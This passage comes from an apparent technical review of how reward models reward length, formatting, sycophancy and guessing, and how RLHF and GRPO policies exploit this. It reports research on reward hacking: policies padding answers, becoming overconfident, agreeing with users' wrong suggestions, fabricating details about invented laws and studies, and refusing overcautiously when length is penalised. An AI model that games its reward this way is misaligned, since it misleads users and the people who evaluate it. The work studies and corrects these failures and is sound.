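Sycophancy was much harder to remove than length or overconfidence. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, removing a single direction cut agreement with wrong suggestions from 50% to 36% on general-knowledge questions but raised it from 76% to 89% on maths. Agreeing with a user is often right, and no single direction in the model's activations seems to separate justified from unjustified agreement.

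### Forecasting the effect of an edit

Once developers find a defect, they usually edit the reward model, for example by adding a penalty or retraining it on different data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues show how to forecast what the edit will do to the policy. Suppose that it changes the score of answer y by Δr(y). In the exact solution of the training objective, this multiplies the answer's probability by exp(Δr(y)/λ), before rescaling. For a small edit, exp(Δr/λ) is approximately 1 + Δr/λ, so the new average of a feature f, such as the number of headers, is

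E[f · (1 + Δr/λ)] / E[1 + Δr/λ] ≈ E[f] + (E[f · Δr] − E[f] · E[Δr]) / λ

The last bracket is the covariance of f and Δr, which gives

change in f ≈ κ · Cov(f, Δr)

with κ = 1/λ. A policy early in training follows the same rule, except that κ is then roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. The covariance has to be computed within each prompt and then averaged over prompts, because training moves probability only between answers to the same prompt.

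In an invented example, a policy gives four answers with equal probability. Two have no headers and are 100 and 200 tokens long, and two have headers and are 300 and 400 tokens long. An edit adds 0.2 to the score of any answer with headers. The covariance of length with this change is 10, so at λ = 0.2 the forecast is 50 extra tokens. The exact solution gives 46, so answers get longer even though the edit rewards only headers.

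To test the forecast, the researchers retrained the proxy on pairs of answers that differed in a single feature, and shifted the preference labels to raise or lower the reward it gave that feature. They made eight versions with different combinations of rewards for the four features, plus a placebo that left the rewards unchanged. They took six trained policies that differed only in their random seeds and trained each for another 200 steps against each of the nine reward models, making 54 runs. Before starting any run, they sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts from every policy, scored the answers with all nine reward models, and finalised their forecasts.

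An alternative to the covariance forecast measures how deleting each feature affects the score, then multiplies the change in that effect by the covariances between features. The two forecasts agree if an edit adds a fixed amount to the score per header or list marker, but real edits also change scores in ways that deletion does not capture. A rule set in advance excluded two of the eight edits because too many answers had reached the length limit. The remaining six edits and four features gave 24 changes to forecast. For 20 of these, the covariance gave the same direction in all six policies, and all 20 directions were correct.

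The deletion-based forecast also predicted the direction of 20 changes correctly, so the covariance forecast was better mainly at predicting their size. The table gives the share of the observed change that each forecast explained, after fitting one value of κ per feature.

| Feature | Covariance | Deletion prices |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |
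| All three | 82% | 50% |

Nearly all of the advantage came from length, which has no deletion price. When the two excluded edits were added back, the covariance explained 83% and deletion prices only 15%. In a harder test, the researchers replaced the proxy with three better reward models and kept the values of κ from the first experiment. The covariance still explained 66% of the change. However, these results all come from one 1.7-billion-parameter policy, and a developer with a different set-up would have to refit κ on a past edit.

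The same formula can forecast unconfirmed reward if unconfirmed reward is substituted for f. In steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked the six edits almost correctly by their effect on unconfirmed reward, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77, so the edits the forecast ranked best tended to be the worst. A short pilot run would have been just as misleading, because the observed ranking also reversed between steps 25 and 200. The three better reward models kept their order throughout.

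The reversal seems to be related to how far each policy moved. Policies moved furthest after edits that lowered the reward for headers, and those that moved further tended to gain more unconfirmed reward later. The researchers did this analysis after seeing the results, and a follow-up test confirmed only part of it. Policies again moved further when the reward for headers was lowered, but gold reward did not fall as they moved further. When the researchers recomputed the covariance late in training, the incentive to remove formatting had doubled under one KL penalty and changed sign under another. They advise developers to repeat the calculation at a later checkpoint with fresh answers from the policy.

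### Why a test on fixed answers cannot certify a repair

Developers often check a repair to a reward model by rescoring a fixed set of answers and confirming that the unwanted feature no longer affects the score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026) prove that no such test can establish that the repair will work in training, even if the true quality of every answer in the set is known. The same repair to the same reward model can help one policy and harm another, with identical results on the fixed answers.

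A simplified version of their own example has three features: length, confident tone and useful information. Only information matters to the user, but the proxy also rewards length by an amount a per unit and tone by some other amount. The repair removes the reward for length. If the features follow a normal distribution under the reference policy, each with a standard deviation of 1, the covariance rule is exact:

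change in tone = −a · (correlation of length and tone) / λ

change in information = −a · (correlation of length and information) / λ

Both correlations belong to the reference policy, and a test on other answers does not measure them. With a = λ = 1, four policies might respond like this:

| Length and tone | Length and information | Change in tone | Change in information | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
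| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | The repair works |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Better answers, but more overconfident |
| −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | One bias replaces another |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | The repair removes useful content |

Lamparth and colleagues call the third outcome reward bias substitution. They observed it when a length penalty made a model's answers shorter but also more overconfident and less accurate.

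The covariance forecast uses answers from the reference policy because they would reveal these correlations. But the forecast fails late, which shows that the information goes out of date as the policy changes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that it is enough to compare the policies trained with and without the repair, if one measures true quality and every unwanted feature. In practice, developers have only a gold measure of quality, and they can rule out substitution only among the features they track.

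Lamparth and colleagues found that none of 30 published works on removing biases reported this evidence. They also retested one published length correction on five reward models. On a set of general prompts, the correction reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 with all prompts pooled. But within individual prompts, the four recent reward models now gave longer answers lower scores, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

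They ask anyone who claims a successful repair to follow four rules:

1. Use the repaired reward model for best-of-n or a short training run, and report the change in quality.
2. Measure features that the repair did not target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
3. Report the scale of the scores before and after. Halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect as doubling λ.
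4. Test at least two reference policies from different model families, and estimate the feature's effect from differences between answers to the same prompt.

### What benchmarks predict about training

Public benchmarks such as RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench measure how often a reward model scores a better answer above a worse one. RM-Bench includes pairs that test whether style affects the score more than substance does. All three use fixed answers, so the theorem applies to them.

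Benchmark scores can also fail to reflect large changes in what a reward model favours. In Fein and colleagues' maths test, removing the length direction from AllenAI-Llama-8B raised its accuracy on long correct answers by 19 points, but its RewardBench 2 accuracy only fell from 79.8% to 77.9%. A higher score also did not mean less sycophancy. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored ten points above Skywork-Qwen-0.6B on RewardBench 2, yet it favoured users' wrong suggestions in 58% of cases, compared with 43% for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. These two percentages come from different sets of questions, because each covers only those the model could answer.

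Evidence on whether benchmark scores predict training results is mixed. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy. They also cite Malik and colleagues, who found that high benchmark scores can fail to carry over to training when the reward model and the policy come from different model families. However, Wang, Zhang and colleagues cite Frick and colleagues (2025), who compared several benchmark measures with the results of RLHF and found that accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor. These findings are compatible, since even the best available predictor can be wrong about a particular reward model. A benchmark is useful for discarding weak candidates, but the choice among the rest should depend on how they score answers from the policy to be trained.

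## Why answers get padded, and how to correct for length and formatting

Researchers have studied answer length more than any other feature that reward models overrate. Language models usually write longer answers after training on human preferences, and much of the extra text can be padding, such as repetition, obvious caveats and summaries of what the answer has just said. Developers cannot simply penalise length, because useful content also adds length.

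### Why length earns reward

Informative answers tend to be longer, so people have some good reason to prefer length. A review of the published evidence by Lamparth and colleagues cites Hu and colleagues (2025), who traced part of the correlation between length and reward to the amount of information in an answer. But the review also cites Zhao and colleagues (2026), who found that a reward model's scores rose little with length beyond roughly 100 tokens.

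Human raters and model judges also tend to favour length for its own sake, though the effect on any one comparison is small. Findeis and colleagues (2025) had a language model apply the rule "prefer the longer answer" to pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. The rule matched 57% of the human votes, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the longer answers were presumably better, so the bias may be smaller than this difference suggests.

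Training can turn this slight bias into a large change because a policy can alter its length so easily. A language model ends an answer by producing a special end marker. Suppose, as a simplification, that the marker has the same probability p₀ at every step. The average length is then 1/p₀, so a probability of 0.5% gives 200 tokens and 0.25% gives 400. The KL cost of moving from p₀ to a new probability p is

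KL = log(p / p₀) + (1/p − 1) · log[(1 − p) / (1 − p₀)]

which comes to 0.31 nats for this doubling of length. Best-of-n with only four draws has a nominal KL of 0.64 nats. A policy has no such cheap way to double the amount of correct information in its answers.

### How much of the gain from RLHF was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the standard algorithm for RLHF, on three sets of preference data. WebGPT contains long answers to general questions with human labels. Stack contains answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a model wrote both a good and a deliberately worse reply.

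The researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bin. If the policy had learned to write better answers, the reward should have risen at every length. They also ran PPO with no reward model at all, using only a score for length:

score = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A simpler comparison used the longest of eight answers from the untrained policy. Simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared the results with the untrained policy's ordinary answers.

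| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain that remained at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length score only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward for length alone therefore did about as well as the learned reward models. The 2% for WebGPT is rough, because the answers before and after training had few lengths in common. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%. On Stack, the untrained answers were already near the length limit, so the policy had less room to gain reward by writing more.

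Any preference the simulated annotators have for long answers does not fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the policy trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Training for length must have changed the answers in some way besides making them longer. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive filler, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by writing more descriptively. Without the KL penalty, the win rate fell from 56% to 53% on WebGPT and from 64% to 51% on RLCD.

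### The same effect without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. It treats

λ · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

as the reward of an answer and adjusts the policy until preferred answers have a higher value than rejected ones. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that it also produces overlong answers. In Anthropic's dialogue data, the preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In a collection of Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Policies trained on this data wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the range of lengths in the data. The smaller λ was, the longer the answers became.

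Their correction starts from the usual training objective with a length penalty of α per token. When they repeat the derivation of DPO with this penalty, one extra term appears in the quantity that training pushes up for each pair:

margin = λ · [log-ratio of preferred answer − log-ratio of rejected answer] + α · [length of preferred answer − length of rejected answer]

Each pair's effect on the policy is weighted by 1/(1 + exp(margin)), so pairs with large margins have little effect. At the start of training the log-ratios are zero, so the margin depends only on the difference in length. With α = 0.01, a pair has a margin of 1 and a weight of 0.27 if the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer, and a margin of −1 and a weight of 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. The policy therefore learns most from pairs in which raters preferred the shorter answer.

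With this term, average answer length stayed much closer to the reference policy's. At the same λ, win rates judged by GPT-4 did not change significantly. Park and colleagues also compared penalised policies with unpenalised ones that wrote equally short answers because of a large λ. The penalised policies had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries, even though they had moved further from the reference policy. A developer who tightens the KL limit only to shorten answers may therefore give up real improvements.

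The penalty did not remove the dependence on length. Lamparth and colleagues point out that in 11 of Park and colleagues' 12 settings, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance in DPO's implicit reward on the penalised policies' own answers. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead changes how DPO counts the tokens of long answers, and reports answers 10% to 40% shorter with better performance.

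### Padding when the labels do not favour length

Developers have since curated preference data against verbosity, so heavily that Fein and colleagues found recent reward models that often penalised long correct answers. But removing the preference for length from the labels does not always stop a policy from lengthening its answers. In Wang, Du and colleagues' testbed, the shorter answer won 55.6% of the preference pairs, yet answers grew longer in all four combinations of policy and proxy.

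| Policy and proxy | Mean length at start | Mean length after 600 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy, Qwen proxy | 224 | 420 |
| Qwen policy, Llama proxy | 218 | 847 |
| Llama policy, Qwen proxy | 224 | 308 |
| Llama policy, Llama proxy | 218 | 553 |

The researchers also compared answers of different lengths to the same prompt, which indicates whether the extra text was useful. Doubling the length was associated with a gold reward about 0.04 standard deviations higher for the Qwen policies and 0.03 to 0.05 lower for the Llama policies. The researchers conjecture that the Qwen policies elaborated while the Llama policies padded.

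Formatting also tends to increase during preference training. Wang, Du and colleagues counted headers, lists and bold text in answers from successive public versions of three open models: Tulu 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B. Between supervised training and the end of DPO, the share of answers with such formatting rose by 24, 23 and 15 percentage points. It stayed flat in the final stage, which rewarded verifiable results and used no reward model. This suggests the preference stage caused the increase, though the models' developers also changed other things between versions.

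Reward models can give style so much weight that they favour the worse answer. Lamparth and colleagues cite results from the RM-Bench benchmark in which the top-ranked reward model chose the better answer 89% of the time when that answer also had the more favourable style, 75% when the styles matched, and 47% when the worse answer had the more favourable style.

### Why wrong answers grow in reasoning models

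Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. Developers usually train them on problems with checkable solutions, so padding cannot impress a rater, but their answers still get longer during training. Some of this growth is useful, because more working lets a model check itself and try other approaches. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) found another possible cause in the training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

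GRPO draws a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Training then raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. The original algorithm averages this signal over each answer's tokens, which gives

weight of each token = advantage / length of the answer

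Suppose a group has two correct answers, each worth 1, and two wrong ones, each worth 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for the correct answers and −1 for the wrong ones.

| Answer | Weight per token, GRPO | Weight per token, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +0.010 | +0.0005 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +0.001 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.010 | −0.0005 |
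| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −0.0005 |

Under GRPO, each token of the long wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty that each token of the short one gets. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the whole long answer also counts as only a tenth as bad. On problems the policy can't solve, training therefore discourages short failures much more than long ones. Among correct answers, dividing by length favours the short ones.

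The corrected version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), divides the signal by the same constant for every answer (1,000 in the table). Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to problems the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails. In the example, dropping it halves the advantages to +0.5 and −0.5. The learning rate can make up for the overall size of the weights, so the important change is that they no longer depend on length.

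Liu and colleagues say only that the bias "may" lead to longer wrong answers, and the main benefit they report is better use of tokens. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) points out that standard GRPO should favour shorter outputs when training uses only correct answers and longer outputs when it uses only wrong ones. When its researchers repeated their comparison of the two with the corrected algorithm, the performance trends stayed the same.

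### Penalising length only in correct answers

Developers who want shorter reasoning often subtract a small amount of reward for each token. If the penalty applies to every answer, it can teach a model to give up early. Suppose the penalty is 0.0001 per token and both answers in a group of two are wrong, one with 100 tokens and one with 1,000. Their rewards are −0.01 and −0.10. The mean is −0.055 and the standard deviation is 0.045, so GRPO gives the short wrong answer an advantage of +1, the same as a correct answer received in the previous example. The penalty is tiny, but it is the only source of difference between the rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies it. This may help explain why penalties applied throughout training made the reasoning collapse in work by Yuan and colleagues (2026), cited by Lamparth and colleagues.

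A safer reward applies the penalty only to correct answers:

reward = 1 − α · length if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

Two wrong answers now earn the same reward whatever their length, so neither gains an advantage. The developer should keep α times the maximum length below 1, or a long correct answer could earn less than a wrong one. With α = 0.0001 and a limit of 5,000 tokens, the longest correct answer still earns 0.5.

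This penalty doesn't shorten wrong answers, so it can supplement the correction to GRPO but not replace it. If every answer in a group is correct, dividing by the standard deviation will again magnify small differences in length. That may be acceptable on easy problems, but it can also train the model to skip checks it needs on harder ones. The method also requires a reliable test of correctness, which open-ended requests don't have.

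### What happened when researchers penalised length in preference training

Singhal and colleagues tried several ways of shortening answers during PPO. One added a bonus that shrank as an answer grew longer. Training with this bonus failed to raise the reward on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, the bonus cut the average length from 94 to 72 tokens, but the policy won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. Leaving the longest answers out of training worked on WebGPT but failed on the other two datasets. On WebGPT, it cut the average length from 230 to 127 tokens, and the policy won 48% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. In every run where training succeeded, answers were still longer than before training.

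Lamparth and colleagues tested what else changes when a penalty succeeds in shortening answers. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on UltraFeedback prompts, against one of the strong recent reward models in Fein and colleagues' tests. The reward was

reward = reward-model score − c · (number of tokens) / 100

with c set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran each setting four times, drew four answers per prompt during training and limited each answer to 256 tokens.

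They then asked each model 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. The model had to answer and state how likely its answer was to be correct, and a judge model compared the answer with the known solution. They also used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers school and university subjects. To test for sycophancy, they challenged the model's answers and counted how often it abandoned a correct one.

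| | Before training | c = 0 | c = 4 | c = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Separation of right from wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned after pushback | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

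Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Separation is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean stated confidence doesn't help tell correct answers from wrong ones. At c = 8, TriviaQA accuracy and all four confidence measures were significantly worse than without the penalty. MMLU accuracy and sycophancy did not change significantly.

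The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, mostly because accuracy fell. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04. Training without the penalty left both measures where they had started, so the penalty caused the change.

Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that reward models score hedged answers lower, as Fein and colleagues had found, and that hedges add tokens. Dropping a hedge therefore avoids some of the length penalty and may also raise the reward-model score. This explanation fits the rise in confidence, but they did not directly test whether the reward model caused it. The explanation also does not account for why the model got so many more questions wrong. They did not measure whether the model refused more often.

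The experiment is also an unusually severe test of a length penalty. Training without the penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, so there was little padding to remove. The setting that clearly did harm cut answers to 11% below their original length. At c = 4, which returned answers to about their original length, the signs of overconfidence were at or near the limit of what four runs could detect. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at c = 8 is also wide, from 0.29 to 0.52, and the results cover one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

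Wang, Du and colleagues had a similar problem with answers that did contain a lot of extra text. When they trained their Qwen policy against the Qwen proxy without a penalty, its answers to evaluation prompts averaged 424 tokens. They used 150-step pilot runs to find a penalty that would keep answers near the reference policy's 240 tokens. Coefficients of 1, 3 and 10 gave averages of 272, 116 and 44 tokens, so they settled on 1.3, which gave 230.

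Over the full 600 steps, the same coefficient shortened answers to 152 tokens. The judges preferred the trained policy to the reference policy on 60.4% of prompts, compared with 66.6% without the penalty. Gold reward fell from 1.67 to 1.27 standard deviations, and the capture index rose from 0.41 to 0.60. The penalised policy was still better than the reference policy, but the penalty had removed some of its real gains and left a larger share of its remaining proxy gain unconfirmed.

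A fixed length penalty subtracts the same amount of reward for every token and has no built-in target length. The policy keeps shortening its answers as long as removing a token reduces the length penalty by more than the combined loss from lower proxy reward and higher KL divergence. As the policy learns to get the same score in fewer words, the length at which the shortening stops can keep falling, so a short pilot run cannot show the final length.

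### Taking length and formatting out of the reward model

Some developers correct the reward model instead, so that it no longer rewards length. The simplest method is to balance the preference data so that longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. Singhal and colleagues measured how balancing the data changed their reward models' accuracy and the correlation between score and length.

| | Accuracy before → after | Correlation with length before → after |
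|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% → 52.6% | 0.72 → −0.13 |
| Stack | 70.0% → 61.9% | 0.55 → −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80.0% → 73.1% | 0.67 → 0.62 |

Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT, but the resulting reward model was barely better than guessing, which suggests that the original had learned little except length. On RLCD, balancing lowered accuracy without removing much of the correlation. Policies trained on the balanced reward models won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO on Stack but only 44% on RLCD, according to Lamparth and colleagues.

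*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) leaves the preference data unchanged and gives the reward model two outputs, or heads. The length head learns a score that correlates with length, and the quality head learns one that does not. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality head. In the paper's tests, this gave a better trade-off between length and quality than length penalties or capping the reward, even when those methods had more tuning.

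The method relies on separating length from quality. If detailed answers are better because they are detailed, some real quality ends up in the discarded head. Lamparth and colleagues cite ODIN as largely preserving the reward model's accuracy, but they also cite a later comparison by Bu and colleagues (2025) in which both data balancing and separate heads lowered accuracy. On prompts where annotators had good reason to prefer the longer answer, the reward models' failure rate more than doubled.

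Formatting, like length, is hard to correct for because some of it helps the reader. A developer can strip headers, bold text and list markers from every answer before the reward model scores it, so that adding them doesn't raise the score. But deletion tests have shown that removing all this formatting lowers the gold score too. A list of steps or a comparison table may be the best way to answer some requests. Stripping the markup therefore makes more sense for conversation and short factual answers than for instructions or reference material.

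### Length-controlled win rates and style control

Evaluations also need a correction, because a judge that favours length will score padding as an improvement. Park and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison of 13-billion-parameter models in which the win rates GPT-4 awarded correlated at 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in the models' answers.

AlpacaEval, a popular automatic benchmark, uses a language model to compare each tested model's answers with those of a baseline. Dubois and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, adjusted its win rates for length. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes the method as a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the instruction and the difference in length. In simplified form,

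P(model wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[model effect + instruction effect + length effect]))

The adjusted win rate is the average prediction with the length effect set to zero. For example, if the model and instruction effects add up to 0.1 and the length effect is 0.5, the raw win rate is 65% and the adjusted one is 52%. The adjustment raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's leaderboard and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98.

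The adjusted score still depends on length. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which changing only the requested length moved one model's adjusted win rate between 23% and 29%. The regression also has to extrapolate when a model's answers are almost always much longer than the baseline's. Even a correct adjustment can underrate a model whose extra text is useful, because the regression cannot separate a judge's preference for length from a preference for the information that made the answer long.

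Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to human votes. Its style control adds terms for differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages, then ranks models only by their estimated strength. Lamparth and colleagues cite an analysis of these votes by Li and colleagues (2024), in which length was a dominant style factor and controlling for it changed the rankings substantially.

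Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 showed how much tuning a model for human votes can affect its leaderboard position. Meta advertised a score that put Llama 4 Maverick second on LMArena, but the entry was an "experimental chat version" that differed from the model released for download and wrote long, chatty answers full of emoji. After complaints, LMArena published about 2,000 of the votes and said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised for human preference. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

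The experimental version had ranked fifth with style control, so the correction accounted for only a small part of the difference. Style control adjusts for length and markup, but not for a friendly tone, enthusiasm or emoji. The two versions may also have differed in ability, so their ranks do not measure the effect of style alone. The more basic problem, which style control could not solve, was that voters had judged a different model from the one people could download. Anyone who relies on a leaderboard should check that the entry is the released version, then compare its rank with and without style control.

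### Choosing a target length

The right length depends on the task, and a correction that works for one task can fail for another. With the published length correction that Lamparth and colleagues retested, the four recent reward models favoured shorter answers on general prompts, but all five models favoured longer answers on school maths problems. When one of the models picked the best of 64 answers to each maths problem, the correction lowered the accuracy of its choices from 71.5% to 67.9%.

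A developer can set a target by collecting answers of different lengths to the same prompts and finding where the gold reward stops rising. This has to be done separately for each kind of task, and again for each new policy, since extra length went with better answers from Wang, Du and colleagues' Qwen policies and worse ones from their Llama policies. What counts as gold also changes with the task:

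- **Factual questions.** The target is the shortest length that preserves accuracy on open-ended questions and leaves room to express real uncertainty.
- **Summaries.** The user or the application often sets a limit, so the developer can test which important points survive within it.
- **Advice and explanations.** Raters should mark missing steps and needless text separately, because a single overall preference mixes the two.
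- **Maths and code.** The developer can plot accuracy against the number of tokens, with easy and hard problems on separate curves. The visible explanation may need a different target from the reasoning that comes before it.

If a user asks for a particular length, that request should override the target.

Singhal and colleagues' length score is one way to build a target length into the reward. With a target of 200 tokens, answers of 100 and 300 tokens both score 0.5, so short answers are penalised as much as long ones. If only excess length is a problem, the developer can penalise just the tokens above the target, but Singhal and colleagues saw similar failures to learn when they tried penalties that began at a threshold.

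Whatever the shape of the penalty, the developer should track average length throughout the run and lower the coefficient when answers fall below the target. The developer can also train with fractions of the planned penalty, such as a quarter, a half and three quarters, and compare the gold reward. If a smaller penalty restores quality, the original was too strong. If quality falls at every strength, the penalty is probably removing useful content, and the developer needs a different correction.

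### What to watch while correcting length

Evaluators need to check stated confidence together with accuracy on open-ended questions. Multiple-choice tests are not enough, because in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 percentage points while MMLU accuracy held steady.

Correcting for length is also likely to make answers less complete. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Wu and colleagues that used separate reward models for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. When the researchers gave relevance more weight, answers became shorter and the other two rewards fell. Refusals can also increase. Miao and colleagues (2025), also cited by Lamparth and colleagues, retested Singhal and colleagues' penalty on three larger or newer models. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was overcautious refusals. They gave examples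 of these refusals but did not compare their number with that in a run without the penalty.

The effect of a length penalty on sycophancy is harder to predict. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the author's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjustment for the model and the post. Disagreeing tactfully seems to take more words, so a length penalty could favour agreement. But the length penalty in their own experiment did not significantly change sycophancy. By contrast, in other work they cite, a policy trained to exploit a reward model's preference for long answers also became more sycophantic.

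A length penalty can reduce or increase formatting. The policy may drop headers and list markers because they use tokens, or it may replace connected explanation with short bullet points. Developers should therefore count headers, list items and bold passages per 100 tokens as well as per answer, since a shorter answer may contain fewer of them only because it has less text.

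## Fabricated answers and the scoring rules that encourage them

Fabrication means stating made-up specifics as fact, such as a false date of birth or the findings of a study that doesn't exist. It comes partly from a model's initial training on text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the resulting model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual scoring rules discourage this.

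### Why guessing beats admitting ignorance

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". An answer with a 30% chance of being correct therefore scores 0.3 points on average, while abstaining scores 0. Even a birthday picked at random scores 1/365 of a point on average, so guessing is always a better strategy than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

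Access to a search engine does not remove this incentive, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading scale could still place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained fabrications. A developer who uses such benchmarks to choose between two otherwise identical models will pick the one that guesses.

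Rewards based only on the final answer have the same flaw. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking that a lucky guess with invented working can receive the same reward as a sound derivation.

### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the rule in the prompt. The developer chooses a confidence threshold t. A correct answer then earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is

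p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score if 30% sure | Average score if 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | 0 |

The first row is ordinary right-or-wrong grading. (The paper's text gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

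The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A wrong drug dose is worse than a wrong quiz answer, so no single penalty suits both. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the prompt to state the threshold. One model can then be the best at every threshold, whereas with a hidden penalty, developers have to guess how cautious the model should be. The researchers also want existing benchmarks to adopt the rule, since a few separate tests for fabrication would not outweigh all the benchmarks that reward guessing.

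A developer can check whether a model follows the rule by asking the same questions at several thresholds. As the threshold rises, the model should answer fewer questions and get a larger share of those answers right. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models do this.

### How two reward models produced opposite failures

Reward models trained on preferences can encourage fabrication too. Wang, Du and colleagues tested this with the two starting policies and twelve trained policies from their testbed. They asked each policy about 300 invented studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies, with names made from random syllables. One question asked for the key provisions of the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". The honest response would be for the policy to say that it could not verify the law. They also asked 300 ordinary factual questions. A judge model labelled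 the answers, and the researchers checked 50 of the labels by hand and found one borderline.

| Policy | Invented details | Real questions: correct | Wrong | No answer | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 83% | 41% | 49% | 10% | −0.08 | −1.06 |
| Llama, before training | 95% | 35% | 44% | 21% | −0.09 | −0.97 |
| Qwen, trained on Qwen reward model | 97% | 35% | 55% | 10% | −0.20 | −1.30 |
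| Llama, trained on Qwen reward model | 100% | 30% | 60% | 10% | −0.30 | −1.50 |
| Qwen, trained on Llama reward model | 17% | 21% | 12% | 67% | 0.09 | −0.15 |
| Llama, trained on Llama reward model | 30% | 2% | 0% | 98% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

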